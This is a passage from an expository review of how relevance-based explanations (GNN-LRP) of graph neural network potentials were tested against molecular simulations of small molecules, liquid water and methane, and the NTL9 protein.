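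One of their checks measured how far the important walks extended. A molecule's energy is roughly a sum of local contributions, while the energies of its outermost electrons depend on the whole molecule, so a network that predicts the electron energies should use interactions over longer distances. In SchNet, the longest important walks spanned 4.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) for the molecule's energy and about 7.0 for the two electron energies. The figures for PaiNN were 3.9 and 7.0.

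For energy, bonds between two nitrogen atoms had the strongest interactions of any pair in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. Esders and colleagues could not say which ranking was right, because chemistry has no agreed value for the strength of a single interaction inside a molecule.

The most useful check came from simulations. They trained five versions of PaiNN on a small protein fragment of 42 atoms, with one to five layers. The more layers a version had, the shorter its cutoff, the distance beyond which atoms don't exchange information directly. All five had errors far below the usual standard for chemical accuracy. They then ran 30 simulations with each and counted how many became unstable, which typically means that the molecule lost an atom:

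| Layers | Cutoff (ångströms) | Force error (kcal/mol/ångström) | Unstable simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 |

The networks with one and two layers had the same force error, yet one failed most of the time and the other never did. Their relevance scores did differ. Interactions should weaken steadily with distance, but in the one-layer network they stopped weakening after about 5 ångströms. In the five-layer network, interactions between equally distant atoms differed in strength by a factor of more than 10,000, which Esders and colleagues suspect is unphysical.

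A second comparison is easier to interpret because only one thing changes. They trained two three-layer networks with a cutoff of 15 ångströms, one with a function that smoothly reduces the influence of distant atoms and one without it. The force errors were almost the same, 0.163 with the function and 0.159 without it. In the network without the function, the interaction strength fell at first, then rose again at long distances. That network failed in 24 of 30 simulations, while the other failed in 1.

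The study tests the models and assumes that GNN-LRP is reliable. It also gives the explanations some indirect support, because the scores pointed to problems that the test errors did not show, and simulations that did not use the scores confirmed those problems. But seven networks are too few to show how reliable this warning is. The explanation for the five-layer network also looks as if it was devised after the fact, because that network's interactions did weaken with distance, as they should.

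Some features of the scores reflect the network's architecture rather than what it has learned. In all the networks with several layers and short cutoffs, the interaction strength fell exponentially with distance, whereas physical forces usually fall more slowly, as a power of the distance. Esders and colleagues attribute the exponential decay to the architecture, because the number of walks between two atoms shrinks exponentially as they move apart. They also compared trained and untrained networks, which helps to separate the effects of learning from those of design, and found that training increased the range of the interactions.

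### Many-body terms in liquids and a protein

The 2025 study by Bonneau and colleagues has the stronger external check of the two molecular studies, the pair-only model that worked for methane but not for water. That model uses no neural network or relevance scores, so its failure on water is independent evidence that interactions among three molecules matter there. This doesn't directly show that the networks rely on such interactions, although a network that reproduces the angles in water must use more than pair interactions.

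The pair scores agreed with known physics too. A positive score means that an interaction raises the energy and so destabilises the liquid. Pairs of molecules that were too close together had large positive scores, as expected, since molecules can't overlap. In water, pairs at the most common distance had negative scores. The scores also faded to zero at longer distances, but this is little evidence of agreement because the networks' cutoff function forces them to.

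The traditional way to split an energy into terms for pairs and triplets is to run the network on a few molecules without the surrounding liquid. This gave noisy and uninformative results. GNN-LRP leaves the liquid intact. The comparison supports the objection to altered inputs, at least for networks trained only on complete liquids.

GNN-LRP also revealed a flaw in one methane network. The scores for some rare groups of three molecules indicated a stabilising effect on the liquid at a distance where repulsion should dominate. The training data contained very few such groups. Ordinary simulations had not shown the problem, probably because the repulsion between pairs was about ten times stronger.

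The scores in this study don't add up to the predicted energy, because the networks use a smooth activation function, SiLU, for which the decomposition is only approximate. Bonneau and colleagues therefore don't express them in units of energy. So scores that don't conserve the output can still agree with independent evidence.

They then studied NTL9, a protein of 39 amino acids, and represented each amino acid by a single bead. Its folded structure, the two routes by which it folds and the effects of certain mutations were already known. In the folded state, the strongest stabilising pairs lay within the protein's sheets and helix. One pair in a sheet, a water-repelling valine and a charged glutamate, had a destabilising score, which is consistent with an established model in which the two repel each other. On each folding route, the scores showed which sheet had already formed, and earlier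 simulations had found the same two routes.

For the mutations, they changed one bead's identity and recomputed the scores. Replacing a water-repelling isoleucine with a polar asparagine weakened its contacts with water-repelling amino acids in the neighbouring sheets. Replacing a leucine with the larger phenylalanine weakened the whole helix and some contacts that didn't involve the changed amino acid. Laboratory experiments had already shown that both positions matter for the protein's stability.

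This too tests the network and the explanation together. The researchers chose two positions that the scores had flagged and that experiments had confirmed, so the result doesn't show how often the scores flag positions that don't matter. But mutations are a promising way to test explanations, since a protein with one amino acid replaced is usually still a possible protein. One could mutate every position in turn. Checking whether the scores predict the change in the network's energy would test the explanation, and comparing that change with laboratory measurements would test the network.
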